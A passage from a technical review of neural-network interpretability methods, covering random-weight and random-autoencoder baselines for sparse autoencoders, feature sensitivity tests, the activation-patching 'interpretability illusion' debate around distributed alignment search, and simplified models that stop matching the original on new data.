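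Some simple algebra makes this less surprising. Suppose the input vectors are already sparse mixtures, $x=Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active whether $W$ is random or learned. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues do not determine whether random networks mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

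Trained and random models did differ in the kind of feature they produced. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

is zero for a feature that fires on one token and grows as its activity spreads over more. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it tended to stay low. Trained models therefore do seem to have more abstract features, but the usual score gives no credit for abstraction.

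Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues as a case where automated scores separated trained from random models. This holds for one test, in which a language model used each description to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely to come next, but not for the median activation score. In that test, median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained model's features and 50 percent, or chance, for the shuffled model's. The two studies mostly agree on the evidence. They sound different because Bricken and colleagues relied on reading the features and checking their effects on predictions, while Heap and colleagues asked what can be concluded from an average automated score.

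### When part of the autoencoder is random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. Their main tests used a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 features. They built three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps every $d_i$ at its random starting value.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each $d_i$ move, but its cosine similarity with the starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
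- The *frozen encoder* keeps every $e_i$ random and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 200 features from its top examples. A language model then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on 50 texts that activated it and 50 that didn't. They summarize the scores as 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In the detailed results for one common design, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88.

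A high score for the two decoder baselines is less surprising than it sounds. The encoder decides which text activates a feature, and in both baselines it could learn freely, so their features do not fire on random text. This makes the result less similar to the BERT result for random directions than it first looks.

The soft-frozen directions aren't very random either. A cosine of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting vector has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given true feature, but a direction can carry much learned information without being that close to one.

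The frozen encoder is the closest match to the random directions in the BERT study, since a dot product with a random vector determines when each feature fires. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would give 0.5. Random directions clearly did worse than learned ones, although some still received convincing descriptions.

| Control | What is random | What remains learned | Result |
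|---|---|---|---|
| *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* | The direction | The language model | Annotators saw patterns about as often as for neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues | The language model's weights | The autoencoder | Higher median automated score, but lower human scores |
| Heap and colleagues | The language model's weights | The autoencoder | Similar automated scores in larger models |
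| Korznikov and colleagues, decoder baselines | Decoder directions, wholly or partly | The language model and the encoder | 0.87 against 0.90 in the summary |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Encoder directions | The language model, thresholds and decoder | About 30 percent of features above 0.7 |

In the decoder baselines, a feature can score nearly 0.90 even though its decoder direction stays close to a random vector, so a high score still can't support the common inference that the autoencoder has found a direction the model itself uses.

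A test on artificial data supports this more directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, mainly the most frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43 percent. So good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the stable directions that the superposition hypothesis predicts.

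None of these controls tests whether a description fails on a new dataset. Even a feature from a random network could keep the same meaning across datasets, as one that fires on the word "file" presumably would.

### Features that miss similar text

The BERT study found neurons that responded to text outside their apparent meaning. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features have the opposite problem and fail to activate on text that fits their meaning. They gave a language model 15 pieces of text that activated a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a vague description can't cause a low score.

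They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. When people compared the texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, they rated 79 percent of those texts "indistinguishable", compared with 83 percent for real examples, which suggests that the generated text was mostly a fair test.

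Six percent probably understates the problem, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. These exclusions removed 79 percent of the features they had sampled from this autoencoder. They also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew wider. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a general feature such as "math" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires instead.

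Small changes to an input can also alter which features appear active. Korznikov and colleagues list this among the documented weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

### Back to neurons

Some researchers have returned to neurons but no longer look for a single description of each. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to split a neuron's top examples into separate concepts, describe each concept, and revise the descriptions according to how well they predict activations. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts across four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The lower range is close to the BERT annotators' average of 2.5 patterns per neuron, but the methods are too different for the agreement to mean much.

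Liu and colleagues drew their examples from both chatbot conversations and web pages, which should reveal more of a neuron's meanings than either source alone. But they combined the two before looking for concepts, so their results can't show whether a neuron appears to mean one thing in conversations and another on web pages. Testing the 2021 finding on these models would require interpreting each neuron separately on each source, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

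## Evidence from intervention: patching and simplified models

A description based on top-activating text shows what tends to accompany a neuron's activity. Even if the description holds on every dataset, the network might not use the neuron for anything. Researchers therefore also change activations and measure the effect on the output. This is a better test of whether an activation matters, but it can mislead in different ways.

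### Activation patching

The most common intervention is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues use these prompts to explain the steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer.
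2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris".

If it does, the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

A component can carry many kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction. If $A$ and $B$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, $v$ is a direction of length one, and $p_A=A\cdot v$ and $p_B=B\cdot v$ are the projection scores, then

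$$B_{\text{patched}}=B+(p_A-p_B)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. To choose $v$, researchers can use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. This may find the direction in which the model stores the information, but it can also find a different one.

### How a patch can switch on an unused direction

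A patch along $v$ can work only if the two prompts have different scores on $v$ and changing the score affects the output. Makelov and colleagues realized that $v$ can get these properties from two unrelated directions. One is a *disconnected* direction, on which the prompts' scores differ but cannot affect the output. The other is a *dormant* direction, on which the scores could affect the output but are the same for both prompts.

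Take a component with two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant. Let $A=(1,0)$, $B=(-1,0)$ and $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Then $p_A-p_B=\sqrt2$, and

$$B_{\text{patched}}=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The dormant coordinate was 0 on both prompts and is now 1, so patching part of the activation can change the output. Copying all of $A$ would have left the output unchanged, because the result, $(1,0)$, differs from $B$ only in the disconnected coordinate.

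Patching along the perpendicular direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, gives $(0,-1)$. The two patches push the dormant coordinate in opposite directions, so their effects cancel when the whole vector is copied. One could therefore say that the model doesn't use this component, or that the component contains two active parts that cancel. Much of the later dispute is about which description is better.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in most MLP layers that sit between two communicating components, even if the MLP layer plays no part in the task. One reason is that many dimensions of an MLP layer's hidden space are disconnected. In GPT-2 Small, there are at least 2,304 of them, because the layer has 3,072 hidden activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. The other reason is that the layer can write in practically any direction of the residual stream, including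 those that later layers respond to.

Their main test is to remove the disconnected part of $v$, which cannot influence the output, and patch along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the disconnected part.

### Names in GPT-2

They tried this on GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should fill in "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out roughly how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

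Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured the percentage fall in the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A fall of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

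| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, while patching the entire layer slightly strengthened it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. For a 100-dimensional subspace, the same change reduced the effect from 62 to 17 percent.

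In another experiment, the researchers patched an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the real layer doesn't show that the layer has learned anything about them.

In the residual stream, DAS found a direction that the model uses, but it took extra checks to confirm this. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so part of the direction counted as disconnected if it did not affect the three main name-copying heads. Removing that part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects those heads' attention, and only the heads already known to send the signal wrote to the direction DAS found.

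### Editing facts

For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues used GPT2-XL and 40 pairs of facts like those about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along directions that DAS found in the MLP layers often switched the model's answer. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the entire layer.

This helps to explain a puzzle about ROME, a method for editing facts in a model. ROME makes a *rank-one edit* to an MLP layer, replacing its output matrix $W$ with $W+ab^\top$. For a hidden activation $u$, the layer's output changes by

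$$(W+ab^\top)u-Wu=(b\cdot u)\,a$$

Patching the layer along a direction also adds a vector to its output. If $a$ is that vector and $b\cdot u=1$, the edit and the patch have the same effect at that token. Conversely, the researchers approximated ROME edits by changing activations along a single direction, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, these interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

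Hase and colleagues had earlier found that ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. This is to be expected if an edit can work through a dormant direction. Such an edit is still successful, since it is meant to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" but largely agree with the measurements. When they repeated the experiment with names, patches gave the intended answer about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream (originally 74.8 percent) and 4 percent in the MLP (originally 4.2 percent).

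Wu and colleagues first object that the definition classifies explanations anyone would accept as illusions. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third neuron obviously carries the input. But its direction, $(0,0,1)$, is the sum of a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculated that patching with the remainder keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so the third neuron would count as an illusion.

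The 20 percent comes from leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder restores the full effect, contrary to a prediction in a footnote of the reply. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes the rescaled test, because the network's output depends only on the direction $(0,2,1)$, and the remainder of any direction that affects the output must point that way. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones here, though it can be more informative in GPT-2, where the remainder can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

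Makelov and colleagues argue more broadly that inputs naturally cause variation in disconnected directions, and that nothing forces a useful representation to avoid them. They concede that their small example depends on the choice of axes, because after a suitable rotation the misleading direction takes the role of the third neuron. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix MLP layers with other components, which seem to do different jobs.

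The second objection is that the observed cases come from the training and scoring methods used in the experiments. GPT-2 gets the names right about 91 percent of the time, so Wu and colleagues regard a result of 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can make a trivial change look large, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of roughly 50 percent.

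GPT-2 was far from that borderline, however. It favored the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and would still favor it by about 6.5 to 1 after losing 46.7 percent of the logit difference. Wu and colleagues' own results also show that accuracy can miss a real contribution. No attention head in layer 8 could change the answer by itself, but combined accuracy fell noticeably when they left out head 6 or head 10.

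The critics have a better case against the factual experiment, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could make a model give one particular answer without revealing anything about how it recalls facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names because it tested directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

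The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that many layers contain strong signals that happen to cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". The experiment with random weights favors Makelov and colleagues' view of what the MLP has learned. But the patch does change the output, so the direction is some evidence of what the network can be made to do.

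### Do patches push activations outside their normal range?

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared patched activations with those that models produce on their own. Patching can produce activations outside the normal range. For example, if normal activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the circle. The researchers found a measurable shift from normal activations with all three methods they tried, including a version of DAS and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders.

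Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs, as when a patch switches on a dormant direction. The side effects may also depend on context, so a patch that seems safe on one set of prompts can change the model's answer on another.

In a small artificial network, researchers trained DAS to make patched activations resemble natural ones with the intended properties. This reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99 percent. But patched activations that look more natural can still use a hidden pathway, and the researchers have no general method for recognizing harmful cases. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patched activations far from the distribution of natural ones and labels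 them pernicious if their effect is large enough. This is a useful warning, but a large effect alone doesn't prove that the pathway is spurious.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So a direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. In the two-coordinate example, the parts change the dormant coordinate by +1 and −1, and the whole changes it by 0.

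This was the usual result across 78 tasks in six small models, where DAS directions had significantly larger effects than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input.

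The training objective was largely responsible. The usual objective keeps rewarding more confident answers. At the last state before the output, DAS trained with it typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of replacing the input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the result was typically within 3 percent of that effect.

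All of these locations were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended patching. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patching experiments partly on the grounds that they follow this advice. Its other, stronger defense is that its method chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, without trying to maximize the effect of a patch.

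Even in the GPT-2 success case, patching the direction has a larger effect (140.7 percent) than patching the whole activation (123.6 percent). The other checks still support that direction, but the extra effect may reflect how DAS chose the direction more than how the model uses it. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison doesn't settle whether such effects are illusions or latent structure.

Makelov and colleagues cite the BERT study as a precedent, but they describe a different error. Neuron 221's apparent meaning changed with the dataset, whereas a misleading patch leads the researcher to credit its effect to the wrong part of the model. Such a patch can keep working on new sentences, so more varied text would not necessarily expose the mistake.

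### Simplified models that stop matching the original

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the BERT result. Researchers often reduce a network's activations to a few dimensions before studying them. Friedman and colleagues put the reduced activations back into the network and checked whether it still made the same predictions, on both familiar data and new kinds of data.

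The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one still open. It does this in the second layer, where an attention head compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token. The researchers used singular value decomposition on 1,000 training sequences to find the main dimensions of these vectors, then discarded the other dimensions.

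The simplified model, with only four dimensions, matched the original almost perfectly on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, even when the bracket types were new. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Someone who studied only the four dimensions would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

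The main dimensions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions. With eight dimensions, the simplified model still failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original model handled correctly.

Another simplification, *one-hot attention*, which gives all of a head's attention to the token with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model well at the nesting depths seen in training. On deeper nesting, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model slightly more often. So even a simplification that isn't fitted to any data can stop matching the original on new inputs.

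Friedman and colleagues found a similar but less uniform problem in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The match between simplified and original attention heads was worse on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not noticeably worse on Java with deeper nesting. In code written by people, other clues may show which bracket comes next.

The gap was largest for tasks that require precise copying or matching. One head appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. When the researchers reduced this head to 16 dimensions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in the other languages.

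As in the BERT study, a conclusion can look sound on one dataset and fail on another. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the dimensions to more varied data would help in some cases, much as it helps to read a neuron's top sentences from several datasets. This might not be enough, because the method keeps the dimensions along which the activations vary most, and a feature that accounts for little of that variation can still matter for unusual inputs.

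Bolukbasi and colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which people gave the same neuron unrelated descriptions on different datasets. The bracket and code experiments compared the predictions of two models, and nobody had to describe a neuron. They show that an approximation can become less accurate on new data, but not that any part of the network changes its apparent meaning.
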